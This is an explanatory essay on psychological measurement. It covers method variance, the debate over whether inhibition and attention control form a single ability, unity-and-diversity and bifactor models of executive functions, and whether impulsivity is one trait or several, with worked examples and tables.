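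Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, which used either verbal or pictorial items. Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the items for about 21% and the subject matter for about 11%. The general factor might be practical competence from working with machinery, but all the tests were multiple choice, so it might also be motivation or skill at taking tests. Campbell and Fiske thought it could not be interpreted without adding more distinct traits and methods. Marsh et al. recently extended Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons to correlations between latent factors.

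### The search for a common factor of inhibition

Method variance is central to a long dispute over inhibition, the ability to suppress dominant responses and ignore distractions. Many researchers prefer the term attention control, sometimes with a broader meaning. In *Should We Stop Thinking about Inhibition?*, Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) looked for this ability in younger and older adults with 11 tasks, including Stroop, flanker, Simon and stop-signal tasks. Most tasks were scored by the difference in response time between two conditions.

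Scores on the tasks were only weakly related. *A Toolbox Approach to Improving the Measurement of Attention Control* (Draheim, Tsukahara and colleagues, 2021), which disputes the conclusion, reports that only 25% of the correlations were statistically significant and only 11% were above .20. Some were negative, so people who did better on one task tended to do worse on another. In a single-factor model, half the tasks had loadings below .20. (A loading is the correlation between a score and the factor, so a loading of .20 means that the factor accounts for 4% of the variance in the score.) The difference scores had an average reliability of .64, which is too high for noise alone to hide a strong shared ability. Correcting for unreliability raises a correlation of .20 between two such scores to .31.

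Another possible culprit is caution. Some people respond fast and accept more errors, while others take their time. The diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, separates this from ability. It describes a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each response. The drift rate, v, is how fast evidence for the correct response builds up, and the boundary separation, a, is the distance between the thresholds, which is larger in cautious people. A third quantity, the non-decision time, covers seeing the stimulus and moving the finger. With no initial bias and the noise scaled to 1,

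average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

where tanh is a function that approaches 1 as av grows. Suppose that conflicting information lowers the drift rate from 3 to 2.5 in two people, so that it harms their processing equally. If a is 1 for one person and 1.5 for the other, the conflict slows the first by 19 milliseconds and the second by 42. By the usual score, the more cautious person seems more than twice as distractible.

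Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty...*, combined this model with a hierarchical one to remove the effects of caution as well as noise. They measured attention control by how much conflict reduced a person's drift rate. They applied the combined model to data from eight tasks in the 2018 study, three experiments by Whitehead and others, and a study by Kane and others. The table gives the range of correlations between tasks for attention control and for caution.

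| Data set | People | Tasks | Attention control | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study, younger adults | 120 | 8 | -.14 to .26 | .06 to .43 |
| 2018 study, older adults | 143 | 8 | -.25 to .27 | -.06 to .37 |
| Whitehead, experiment 1 | 178 | 3 | -.02 to .14 | .37 to .46 |
| Whitehead, experiment 2 | 195 | 3 | .14 to .31 | .49 to .53 |
| Whitehead, experiment 3 | 210 | 3 | .17 to .30 | .51 to .60 |
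| Kane | 443 | 4 | .00 to .32 | .32 to .63 |

People who were cautious on one task were usually cautious on the others, at least among younger adults. The tasks therefore share a stable style of responding, which most researchers would count as method variance. Scores for the ability the tasks are supposed to measure were barely correlated across tasks.

Rey-Mermet and colleagues concluded that attention control has little support as a measurable trait. This conclusion is well founded as a case against a strong common ability, since only 3 of the 71 intervals for the correlations reached .50. It is less secure against a weak one, because the probability that all three correlations are positive was .86 in the second Whitehead experiment and .97 in the third. The criteria for a coherent factor also required a factor reliability (the share of variance in the combined score that comes from the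 factor) of about .70. If all the correlations are equal, three tasks need to correlate at about .44 to meet this criterion, but eight tasks need only about .23. Three tasks that correlate at .25 would therefore fail it even if a modest common ability existed.

Such analyses can find a coherent factor for some abilities. In a poster on 110 young adults, Rey-Mermet reported a factor reliability of .67 for three tasks that measured how people remove outdated information from memory, but only .18 for five inhibition tasks in the same people. However, the three memory tasks were digit, letter and word versions of updating, so a shared procedure could account for some of their agreement. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, they are closer to three forms of one test than to three independent methods.

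### Are difference scores to blame?

Randall Engle's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology thinks the tasks are at fault. Draheim and colleagues argue that subtracting one response time from another produces unreliable scores, and that these scores still reflect caution and general speed. They also consider weak correlations poor evidence for separate abilities, because many flaws in a study can produce them.

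Draheim and colleagues propose scoring accuracy instead, in tasks where speed barely matters. When people have enough time to reach their best accuracy, large differences in response time go with only tiny differences in accuracy. The researchers gave existing, modified and new attention tasks to more than 400 people and included 396 in the final analysis. The accuracy-based scores were more reliable than the traditional Stroop and flanker scores, correlated more strongly with one another and formed a more coherent factor. They were also more closely related to working memory capacity (how much information a person can hold in mind and use) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). The researchers concluded that attention control is unitary.

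The disagreement is about what the better scores measure. Rey-Mermet and colleagues report that in some of the tasks, people had to respond before a deadline. After every 16 trials, the deadline became shorter if they got at least 15 right and longer if they did not. The final deadline was their score. But trials with and without conflict both affected the deadline, so a person could get a good score by being fast and accurate in general.

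In a 2019 study, Rey-Mermet's team tried to set deadlines in a way that would prevent this. They based each person's deadline on trials with no distracting information (in the Stroop task, a row of red Xs) and then kept it fixed. The score was how many more errors the person made on trials with conflict than on trials without it. This score reflects accuracy, as Engle's group recommends, but it also corrects for how well someone does the basic task. Rey-Mermet's team found no coherent factor. Draheim and colleagues reply that differences in accuracy are no better than differences in response time. They may be right about reliability, but without the subtraction, scores also reflect any general ability that helps people on both kinds of trial.

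The 2025 reanalysis also used a model that avoids subtraction. The researchers fitted one factor to the drift rates from all trials and a second factor only to those from conflict trials. The first factor captures general efficiency, and the second should capture any attention control that the tasks share. In the five data sets for which they could fit this model, the second factor's reliability was between .04 and .13, below their minimum of .20 for this kind of model. This weakens the argument that subtraction hides a common ability in the traditional tasks. The analysis does not test the new tasks, because the diffusion model gives biased results when a deadline cuts off slow responses.

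### Control, speed or general ability

Draheim and colleagues treat their tasks' close relation to intelligence as a strength, but tasks that measured general ability would also be expected to show it. Campbell and Fiske warned that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence from Thorndike's study. Three of its parts correlated with one another at .23 to .31. Each part correlated more strongly, at .31 to .48, with the corresponding part of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the test gave no sign of measuring a separate trait.

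Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, made a similar comparison for executive functions. They gave 148 people tasks that involved inhibition, switching between tasks or updating memory, along with three very simple decision tasks that made minimal demands on any of these. When they used drift rates as scores, the executive tasks shared a single common factor. Speed on the simple tasks accounted for all the variance in this factor, leaving none specific to executive functions. Draheim and colleagues had developed different tasks, but the result shows that tasks can share a common factor without sharing any control, so a common factor alone is not enough to show that Draheim's tasks measure attention control.

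Craig Hedge and others found a related result using a version of the diffusion model that includes a separate process for conflict. As Rey-Mermet and colleagues summarize it, the average correlation between tasks was .32 for drift rate, which in that model reflects processing speed after the conflict is over. It was .54 for caution and .04 for the quantities that describe the conflict itself. The last figure is uncertain because the extra process makes the model more likely to fit noise. The researchers also correlated their estimates without allowing for error in them.

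Hedge's team also found in simulations that even if the conflict processes in two tasks were very strongly correlated, the ordinary scores might not be, because speed and caution also affect them. Campbell and Fiske's approach is meant to detect this kind of concealment. Weak correlations between ordinary Stroop and flanker scores are therefore poor evidence on whether people have a common ability to handle conflict. Models that try to isolate the conflict process provide better evidence, and so far studies using them have found at most a weak relation.

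Engle's group has since argued that the explanation from speed has the direction of explanation reversed. Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, examined inspection time, the shortest display at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. People can take as long as they like to answer, so responding quickly is no advantage. Inspection time correlates with intelligence at about -.3, or -.5 after correction. Supporters of mental speed theories take this as evidence that people are smarter because they process information faster.

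Tsukahara and colleagues found that attention control statistically explained the relation between inspection time and fluid intelligence. Inspection time and attention control remained correlated after the researchers controlled for other measures of processing speed. Both also predicted how much people's accuracy declined as they had to keep paying attention, while the other speed measures did not. Both results would be unlikely if the attention tasks measured only ordinary processing speed. The researchers suggest that focusing better causes people to take in information faster.

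These findings make speed alone a less plausible explanation, but they do not rule out general ability. "Statistically explained" means that the correlation between inspection time and intelligence largely disappears among people with equal attention scores. That would happen if attention drives both, but also if a broad ability drives all three and several attention tasks together measure it better than a single inspection-time task does. The result from Löffler and colleagues has the same problem, since even a simple decision task requires attention.

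Tsukahara and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in which 25 people did an inspection-time task while repeating speech they heard. When they had to prioritize the speech, people with higher intelligence did worse on the inspection-time task, reversing the usual relation. This suggests that the task depends on where people direct their attention, although the sample is very small.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Tsukahara and colleagues count the ability to focus intensely and for a sustained period as attention control, even when the task involves no conflict. Oberauer, in *The Meaning of Attention Control*, defines it as the ability to prioritize the mental representations that matter for the current goal. Good performance on a demanding task may reflect that ability, but under this definition a researcher has to show that prioritizing, rather than another ability, produced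 the score. Both sides could be partly right, because a factor for sustained focus could exist even if people have no general ability to resist misleading information.

### How much of the stop-signal time is stopping?

A single score can also include differences between people that come from the method of measurement. Thousands of studies treat the stopping time from the stop-signal task, one of the 11 tasks in the 2018 study, as a measure of inhibition. That time includes how long the signal takes to travel from the eye to the parts of the brain that make the decision, and how long the decision takes to reach the muscles. People differ in these delays for reasons that may have nothing to do with self-control.

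Researchers can estimate this sensory and motor delay from people's failures to stop. The fastest failed stops have the same distribution of response times as trials without a signal, because those responses could no longer be stopped when the signal arrived. The two distributions separate only once the signal begins to have an effect, and the delay is the time from the signal to that point. In a sample of 37 people, the delay made up 192 of the 266 milliseconds it took on average to stop a button press, and it explained 40% of the differences in stopping time between people. For eye movements, the delay made up only 60 of 174 milliseconds and explained 7% of the differences.

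Subtracting the delay can change a conclusion. People seemed to need 92 milliseconds longer to cancel a button press than to cancel an eye movement, but with the delay subtracted, they needed 37 milliseconds less. In an earlier experiment, stopping took 29 milliseconds longer with a dim stop signal than with a bright one, and 18 of those milliseconds came from the delay.

Even without the delay, the score depends on how often people try to stop as well as on how fast they can. To isolate speed, researchers mixed stop signals with similar signals that people had to ignore. Both signals disturb responses at first, so the purer measure of speed is how much later their effects begin to differ. Hand and eye responses serve here as two methods of measuring one trait. Ordinary stopping times correlated at .65 between hand and eye, while the purer measure correlated more weakly. Some of the .65 may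 therefore reflect factors other than stopping speed, such as how often people try to stop. But the purer measure is also noisy enough to give seven people impossible negative values for button presses, and that noise would lower the correlation too.

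## Can a construct be one thing and several at once?

A set of tasks can all draw on one broad ability while smaller groups of them also draw on narrower ones. The tasks may then correlate weakly even if each is measured well, and asking whether they reflect one ability or several is misleading because they reflect both. Teuber raised this possibility for the frontal lobes in a 1972 review, and his phrase "unity and diversity" is now the name of the best-known account of the executive functions.

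### Nine tasks and three abilities

Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested 137 college students on three abilities: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting a dominant response. For each ability, they chose three tasks that looked different on the surface. In one shifting task, students alternated between adding 3 to numbers and subtracting 3 from them. In one updating task, they kept track of the latest letters in a sequence. The inhibition tasks were the Stroop task, the stop-signal task and the antisaccade task, in which people must look away from a sudden flash.

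The 36 correlations between tasks ranged from -.05 to .34. The table gives the average correlation within each group of tasks (on the diagonal) and between groups, with the correlation between the latent factors in parentheses.

| | Shifting | Updating | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | .29 | .16 (.56) | .09 (.42) |
| Updating | | .25 | .14 (.63) |
| Inhibition | | | .19 |

Earlier researchers often used low correlations between executive tasks to argue for splitting the executive functions. Miyake and colleagues objected that every executive task also draws on other abilities, such as telling colors apart or doing arithmetic. They called this the task impurity problem. These other demands lower the correlations between tasks, just as differences in method do.

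A latent factor keeps only what the tasks in a group share. The calculation works much like Spearman's correction, but uses the average correlation within each group in place of the reliability. For updating and inhibition, the averages in the table give .14 / √(.25 × .19) = .64, close to the .63 from the full model. This adjustment is much larger than correcting for noise. The stop-signal and antisaccade scores had reliabilities of .92 and .77, so Spearman's correction would raise the correlation between them only from .19 to .23. Most of the variance in each score was stable but specific to that task.

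The larger adjustment also needs a stronger assumption, that the tasks in a group share only the intended ability. All three shifting scores were response times and all three updating scores were accuracies, so the two factors might differ partly because of the scoring. Miyake and colleagues replied that the inhibition group mixed both kinds of score and still fit the model without large errors. This offers some reassurance, but a sample of 137 people gives only a limited chance of detecting such errors.

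The researchers compared their three-factor model with simpler ones to find out whether they needed all three factors. The chi-square statistic measures how far a model's predictions are from the relations between scores in the data. Simplifying a model never lowers chi-square, so researchers check whether it rises by more than chance would produce. At the usual 5% level, the increase has to exceed 3.84 if the simpler model fixes one correlation between factors, and 7.81 if it fixes three.

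| Model | Chi-square | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Three correlated factors | 20.29 | |
| Updating and inhibition merged | 24.29 | 4.00 |
| Shifting and inhibition merged | 29.17 | 8.88 |
| Shifting and updating merged | 29.35 | 9.06 |
| One factor | 36.17 | 15.88 |
| Three unrelated factors | 47.03 | 26.74 |

Every simpler model fit significantly worse, so the data are evidence against both a single ability and three unrelated ones. The evidence for separating updating from inhibition is weak, because combining them worsened the fit by barely enough to be significant, and the 95% interval for their correlation was .30 to .96.

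The three factors also predicted performance on different tasks in the same students. Students who were better at shifting were less likely to persist with an outdated rule in a card-sorting test. Those with better inhibition needed fewer moves to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. Updating was the best predictor of how many words students could remember while checking arithmetic. None of the factors clearly predicted how well students did two tasks at once. A psychologist who wants to predict card sorting therefore has some reason to measure shifting separately, even though it overlaps with the other two abilities.

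### Three models for one table of correlations

Miyake and colleagues used a correlated-factor model, in which each task reflects one factor and the factors correlate. This model records the overlap between abilities without explaining it. A higher-order model adds a general factor that influences these factors, which in turn influence the tasks. In a bifactor model, the general factor influences every task directly, each group of tasks also has its own specific factor, and none of the factors correlate.

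An invented example shows how similar these models can be. Suppose that nine tasks form three groups of three, and that every task has a loading of .4 on the general factor and .5 on its group's specific factor. To get the correlation between two tasks, multiply their loadings on each factor they share and add the results:

tasks in different groups: r = .4 × .4 = .16

tasks in the same group: r = .4 × .4 + .5 × .5 = .41

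A correlated-factor model produces exactly the same correlations if every task loads .64 on its group's factor and the factors correlate at .39. A higher-order model does too, if each group factor also loads .62 on a general factor. A researcher who fitted only the correlated-factor model would report three abilities that correlate at .39, and might split the construct. Another researcher could fit the bifactor model to the same data and report a general factor on which all nine tasks load.

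Higher-order and bifactor models can differ when the loadings are uneven. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects the tasks only through the group factors, so the ratio of general to specific loadings must be the same for every task in a group. A bifactor model lets this ratio vary. With only three groups, the correlated-factor and higher-order models usually fit equally well, because three correlations between factors are just enough to estimate three loadings on a general factor.

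### How much of a total score is general?

Correlations of .16 look like a poor reason to add up nine scores. But the general factor affects all nine tasks, so its contributions accumulate in the total, while the parts unique to each task partly cancel out. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the general factor:

omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total

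If each score in the example has a variance of 1, the general factor contributes (9 × .4)² = 12.96 to the variance of the total. Each specific factor contributes (3 × .5)² = 2.25, or 6.75 for all three. The part unique to each task, including noise, contributes 1 - .41 = .59, or 5.31 for all nine. The total variance is 25.02, so omega hierarchical is 12.96 / 25.02, or .52.

The general factor therefore accounts for about 52% of the variance in the total score but only 16% of the variance in any one task. It correlates at .72 with the total and at .40 with a single task. If the general factor correlated at .50 with an outcome unrelated to the other sources of variance in the scores, the total would correlate with that outcome at .36 and a single task at .20.

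The student data happen to give almost the same figure. If all nine tasks had equal loadings, their average correlations of .24 within groups and .13 between groups would make omega hierarchical about .52.

Adding new kinds of tasks helps more than adding similar ones. Doubling the example to 18 tasks raises omega hierarchical to .68 if the new tasks form three new groups, but only to .58 if they join the existing groups.

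Weak correlations between tasks can thus coexist with a useful common score, whether the scores come from people or from language models. But omega hierarchical includes variance from anything all the tasks share, even a testing method. The total score is also a poor substitute for a score on one group of tasks. In the example, a score from one group's three tasks gets 41% of its variance from that group's specific factor and only 26% from the general factor. A researcher who cares about that group's specific ability should keep its score separate.

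### A common factor with two specific ones

Naomi Friedman's group later replaced the correlated factors with an incomplete bifactor model, using data from the Colorado Longitudinal Twin Study. All nine tasks loaded on a common factor, and the updating and shifting tasks each also had a specific factor. The inhibition tasks had no specific factor because the common factor already accounted for what they shared. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) call this a nested factor model in their review, *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*.

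Friedman's group thinks the common factor reflects how well people keep a goal in mind and use it to guide what they do. This would explain why inhibition has no factor of its own. For example, to name the color of a word without reading it, a person mainly has to keep the instruction in mind. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* adds that stopping a response may itself be relatively automatic.

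The missing factor could also mean that inhibition tasks have little in common, as critics of those tasks argue. In the adult studies that Karr and colleagues reanalyzed, inhibition tasks correlated with each other at only .16 on average, compared with .30 for shifting and .38 for updating. Inhibition also doesn't stand out in the original student data. The correlations between the three factors imply that updating was closest to a general factor, with a loading of .92, compared with .69 for inhibition and .61 for shifting, although the estimates are too imprecise to be confident of that order.

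Twin studies can test whether the factors are more than a convenient summary of correlations. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike on a trait than fraternal twins, genes are probably part of the reason. Friedman's group found that genetic differences accounted for 25% to 55% of the variance in single tasks but more than 75% of the variance in the factors, which contain much less noise. Preliminary results also showed that the factors were very stable between ages 17 and 23, with correlations of .82 for the common factor, 1.00 for the updating-specific factor and .93 for the shifting-specific factor.

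These findings make it unlikely that the factors are just noise. They don't show which abilities the factors reflect, since a factor for general speed could be equally heritable and stable. The researchers also inferred that separate sets of genes influence the common and specific factors, but their model partly builds in this separation by treating the factors as unrelated.

A better reason to keep the parts separate is that they relate differently to other measures. When the twins were toddlers, researchers showed them an attractive toy and told them not to touch it for 30 seconds. At age 17, children who had shown more self-restraint scored .60 standard deviations higher on the common factor, .42 lower on the shifting-specific factor, and about the same on the updating-specific factor. On a task that loaded .5 on both the common and the shifting-specific factors, the two differences would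 nearly cancel, leaving .09 standard deviations. Someone using only that task would wrongly conclude that early self-restraint had almost no relation to later executive abilities. The opposite effects may arise because people who hold on to a goal firmly find it harder to switch to another.

Intelligence shows a similar pattern. In a study by Friedman's group, it correlated at .51 with the common factor, .49 with the updating-specific factor and -.24 with the shifting-specific factor. *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* reports weaker correlations in the same directions for 924 people (.32, .14 and -.07). The contrast between the common and shifting-specific factors replicated better than the size of any one correlation.

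### How often do the same factors reappear?

Karr and colleagues reviewed factor studies of executive tasks covering 46 samples and 9,756 people. Nearly all the published models fit extremely well, which is suspicious because the studies had, on average, only a 44% chance of demonstrating close fit even if their model was perfectly correct.

To see how dependable the models were, Karr and colleagues took the correlations from 21 of the samples and simulated 5,000 data sets from each, all the same size as the original sample. They fitted seven models to every data set and accepted a model if it converged on a possible solution and fit adequately by a standard index. The table shows the average results for four of the models in the ten adult samples, using lenient cutoffs for two indexes, the CFI and the RMSEA.

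| Model | Converged | Accepted by CFI | Accepted by RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 95% | 8% | 13% |
| Updating and inhibition merged | 71% | 19% | 36% |
| Three correlated factors | 45% | 25% | 32% |
| Nested factor | 57% | 41% | 42% |

The full bifactor model, with a specific factor for inhibition, converged in only 24% of the adult data sets. In children and adolescents, the one-factor model had the highest acceptance rate, at only 32% to 36%.

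Even the models the original researchers had published passed the lenient cutoffs in only 37% to 44% of the simulated adult data sets. Only 10% met the stricter CFI cutoff that almost every published model had met. Karr and colleagues suspect that researchers publish the models that happen to fit and leave the others unpublished. Researchers can also score a task in many ways. The adult studies alone used six different scores for Stroop-type tasks, so a researcher whose model fails can try another score.

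The simulations probably exaggerate the problem. The correlations in each original sample already differ from the true ones by chance, and simulating new data adds more chance variation. Even a correct model would therefore fit the simulated data worse than it would fit a fresh sample of people. Karr and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also fail to converge because the sample is small or the tasks share too little variance. In three of the best studies, which used the same set of tasks, the nested factor model converged in 89% to 96% of the simulations and passed the lenient cutoffs in 72% to 96%. But when Karr's team compared it with the other models by RMSEA, it was preferred only 10% to 22% of the time.

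### Why a good fit proves little

Bifactor models have so many loadings that they can fit well even when they misrepresent the construct. Nine tasks produce 36 correlations. A one-factor model fits them with nine loadings, a correlated-factor model with nine loadings and three correlations between factors, and a full bifactor model with 18 loadings.

The specific factors are especially hard to refute when each has only three tasks. Three tasks have three correlations with one another, and the three specific loadings can usually match exactly what the general factor leaves unexplained in them, as long as the remainders are positive and not too uneven. The correlations within groups therefore barely test the model. If two tasks in a group share a procedure, or correlate by coincidence, the specific loadings usually adjust to fit that as well.

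Researchers can penalize a model for its complexity, but which model they choose then depends on the penalty. When Karr and colleagues used CFI to choose the best model for each adult data set, they chose the nested factor model most often, but in only 26% to 30% of cases. When they used RMSEA, which penalizes complexity more, they chose the one-factor model most often, but in only 26% to 32%.

A good fit doesn't show what a model's general factor is. The factor could be intelligence, but correlations of .51 and .32 are too low for the two to be identical. It is harder to rule out that the factor reflects shared features of the tests, since anyone who concentrates and follows instructions carefully will do better on all of them. The tasks could also all correlate positively with one another without having a single common cause.

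Löffler and colleagues, who explain the common factor as processing speed, also found that the number of factors depended on how they scored the tasks. When they used the 2000 study's scoring, the inhibition factor had no significant variance. When they used response times from the harder inhibition trials, without subtracting those from easier trials, they found three factors that correlated at .33 to .48 in absolute value. With drift rates from the harder condition of every task, the correlations rose to between .75 and .89, and they concluded that one factor was enough. Mixing speed and accuracy scores may therefore have produced some of the original diversity, and some of the unity in the new analysis may come from scores that include general efficiency.

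Löffler and colleagues' case for a single factor is also a closer call than it sounds. Removing the parts specific to shifting, updating and inhibition raised chi-square by 13.60, well above the threshold of 7.81 for removing three parameters. By the test Miyake and colleagues used, those parts should have stayed in the model. Löffler and colleagues instead used the AIC, which worsened by less than the difference of 10 they required.

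Each group concedes something to the others. Miyake and colleagues accept that they could not completely rule out shared demands unrelated to executive control, and that their results might not apply beyond college students. They never presented shifting, updating and inhibition as a complete list of executive functions or as basic units of thought. Karr and colleagues doubt every model, but they still see evidence of both unity and diversity in adults and tentatively support the nested factor model. Löffler and colleagues mostly reproduced the three original factors before they changed the scoring, and they call the drift rate only an approximation of the underlying processes. The groups still disagree about how much the specific abilities add to the common one, and about whether the common one involves executive control at all.

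## Is impulsivity one trait or several unrelated ones?

Psychologists have called people impulsive for speaking without thinking, for choosing $10 today over $30 next month, and for pressing a key when they should hold back. Many researchers now think these behaviors reflect more than one trait, but they disagree about how many traits there are and whether those traits have enough in common to share a name. Duckworth and Kern found at least a dozen proposals for dividing impulsivity. Some separate kinds of behavior, such as acting rashly when upset and seeking thrills. Others separate questionnaires from computer tasks, which makes it harder to tell whether they distinguish different traits or only different ways of measuring.

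### The five traits of the UPPS-P

In 2001, Whiteside and Lynam gave a large group of undergraduates several existing questionnaires and ran a factor analysis on the items. They found four factors, which they interpreted as separate processes that all lead to impulsive-looking behavior. Later researchers added a fifth, positive urgency, to make the 59-item UPPS-P scale.

| Trait | What a person with a high score tends to do |
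|---|---|
| Negative urgency | Act rashly in a bad mood |
| Positive urgency | Act rashly in a good mood |
| Lack of premeditation | Act without thinking about the consequences |
| Lack of perseverance | Give up on boring or difficult tasks |
| Sensation seeking | Look for exciting and risky activities |

Each of the original four traits corresponds to a broader trait in an older model of personality. Urgency goes with neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions), premeditation and perseverance with conscientiousness, and sensation seeking with extraversion. *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors* (2013), a meta-analysis by Sharma, Markon and Clark, pooled results for the common questionnaires and found three factors that match nearly the same broad traits.

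Correlations between questionnaires support only part of this division. Duckworth and Kern sorted 80 popular scales by the four original traits. Sensation-seeking scales correlated more strongly with each other than with the other scales, but scales for urgency, premeditation or perseverance did not consistently correlate more strongly with each other than with scales for the other two. However, Duckworth and Kern had to judge which trait each scale measured and counted some scales toward several traits, which would make distinct traits look more alike.

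### Choice, action and personality

Another common division has three parts. Impulsive choice is a preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later, which psychologists call delay discounting. Impulsive action is a failure to hold back a response, as in the stop-signal task. Impulsive personality is what the questionnaires measure.

Researchers usually describe delay discounting with a single number for each person, k:

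value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth $77 today to someone with a k of .01 and $40 to someone with a k of .05.

Researchers in Chicago and Georgia tested the three-part division on 1,252 adults aged 18 to 30. They measured choice with two delay discounting measures, action with three inhibition tasks, and personality with two questionnaires, the UPPS-P and the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale. A three-factor model fit better than models with one or two factors. The personality factor had only small correlations with the other two, and the choice and action factors were practically unrelated. The researchers concluded that scientists should stop using "impulsivity" as a single term.

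The researchers acknowledged that each part of this division has its own method of measurement, but replied that choice and action were still separate even though both were measured with tasks. But those tasks also differ in format, since discounting tasks measure preferences and have no right answers, while inhibition tasks count errors. Three of the four discounting scores also came from a single set of 27 choices and differed only in the size of the reward, so they were bound to correlate strongly. The inhibition scores were much noisier. One task had only 12 trials on which people had to hold back, so chance alone would typically shift the score of someone who fails half of such trials in the long run by about 14 percentage points.

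The two questionnaires in the same data make a better comparison because they share a method. When the researchers gave each questionnaire its own factor, the two factors correlated at .995. So the questionnaires appear to measure the same thing under different names, except for sensation seeking, which the researchers had dropped because it barely loaded on the personality factor.

### The case for dropping the word

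Strickland and Johnson (2020) argue in *Rejecting impulsivity as a psychological construct* that psychologists should abandon the term "impulsivity" and study its supposed parts under their own names. Their psychometric, neural, clinical and sociocultural arguments need different kinds of evidence.

The psychometric argument against treating impulsivity as one trait is that traits and behaviors such as response inhibition and delay discounting are largely uncorrelated and do not load on a single factor. The evidence for this consists entirely of correlations across individuals, so noise and differences in method could explain some of the weakness of those correlations.

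They report that neuroscientists have found no central mechanism for impulsive behavior, and that different kinds of impulsivity depend on separate brain regions and chemical systems. Researchers can test this causal claim with experiments on people and animals. If one drug improved stopping but did not affect delay discounting, and another did the reverse, the two behaviors would have at least partly separate causes, even if people's scores on them correlated well. Separate systems could still share a common influence, so this kind of evidence is better at showing that two behaviors differ than that they have nothing in common.

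In their clinical argument, Strickland and Johnson say that the types of impulsivity lead to health problems by different routes, and that measures of them differ in how well they predict outcomes. Both points depend heavily on correlations with outside variables, not just correlations among the measures. Strickland and Johnson also say that the measures respond differently to drugs and to behavioral and cognitive treatments, which researchers can establish by experiment.

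Their sociocultural argument is that an umbrella term like "impulsivity" encourages misunderstanding and poor hypotheses, and makes findings look inconsistent when they are not. For example, one clinical trial might measure stopping and report that a drug reduces impulsivity, while another measures discounting and reports that it does not. The results would seem to conflict, although both could be right. This argument doesn't itself rely on correlations, but it assumes that the types are distinct.

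In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychologists* (2020), Johnson compares addiction to being bad at basketball. A person can be bad at basketball because they are short, can't dribble or never pass the ball, but height and selfishness are still different traits. Several unrelated traits could likewise contribute to addiction. The analogy is a good reason not to infer a common cause from a common outcome, but an overall rating of a player may still be useful to a coach choosing a team.

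### Why questionnaires and tasks disagree

The most consistent finding about impulsivity is that questionnaires and tasks correlate only weakly. Duckworth and Kern pooled 236 studies and found that self-report questionnaires correlated at only .10 with executive tasks and .15 with delay tasks. *Measurement of Constructs Using Self-Report and Behavioral Lab Tasks*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies on impulsivity alone, reports an average correlation of .097. Sharma, Markon and Clark also found that the two kinds of measure were weakly or very weakly related.

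In Duckworth and Kern's data, the correlation between two impulsivity measures depended far more on the types of measure compared than on who took part. Measure type explained 53% of the variation in correlations, participants' sex explained less than 1%, and whether the sample included people with a disorder explained about 1%.

*Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) gives the low reliability of many tasks as one of two reasons for the weak correlations. Low reliability explains only part of the weakness. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and a task has a reliability of .50, an observed correlation of .10 rises only to .16 after correction for unreliability. With a task reliability of .25, it rises to .22.

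The other reason is that people respond to the two kinds of measure differently. A task records how well someone performs in an unusual, highly structured situation, usually while trying their best, whereas a questionnaire records how people see their own typical behavior across many everyday situations. Dang and colleagues illustrate the difference with empathy. People high in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism describe themselves as less empathic but do not score differently on reliable behavioral tests of empathy, so they seem able to empathize but not inclined to. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* also attributes the weak correlations to more than poor measurement and lists six ways in which ratings and tasks differ.

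Questionnaires and tasks may therefore measure different attributes. But a difference between typical behavior and best performance would probably appear for almost any attribute, including empathy, so it doesn't show that there are different kinds of impulsivity. To show that, researchers would have to measure each of two kinds with both questionnaires and tasks, and the results would have to pass Campbell and Fiske's checks.

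Existing data show little sign that questionnaire traits correlate more strongly with the tasks that match them best. Coskunpinar and colleagues found six significant correlations between particular questionnaire traits and particular tasks, all between .099 and .134. Lack of planning should correlate more strongly than thrill seeking with delay tasks, which measure preference for immediate rewards, but the correlations were .134 and .131. Duckworth and Kern found slightly more of a pattern. Delay tasks correlated at .18 with sensation-seeking questionnaires and .13 with other questionnaires, while executive tasks correlated at .07 and .11. A real difference in content could produce this reversal, but neither gap between correlations was statistically significant.

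### Comparing relations with outside variables

A better test is the comparison that Blötner recommends, of how two measures relate to outside variables such as depression or drug use. Suppose that measures X and Y load a and b on a single construct, and that nothing else in their scores is related to the outcomes. For any outcome Z,

r(X, Z) / r(Y, Z) = a / b

If X correlates with the construct at a = .8 and Y at b = .4, X will correlate twice as strongly as Y with every outcome. For example, an outcome that correlates at .50 with the construct will correlate at .40 with X and .20 with Y. Noise can make Y a worse predictor of every outcome, but it cannot make X better at predicting depression and Y better at predicting drug use. That pattern requires a second construct, or a feature of one measure that is related to an outcome.

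Many reported differences do not meet this standard. In the study of 1,252 young adults, impulsive personality was related to drinking, drug use and smoking. Impulsive choice was related to drinking and, to some extent, smoking, while impulsive action was not related to any substance use. The researchers saw this as evidence that the three forms of impulsivity are distinct. But three measures of one construct would give the same pattern if the questionnaires measured it well, the discounting tasks less well and the inhibition tasks badly. The questionnaires may also have correlated more strongly with substance use because participants reported both themselves.

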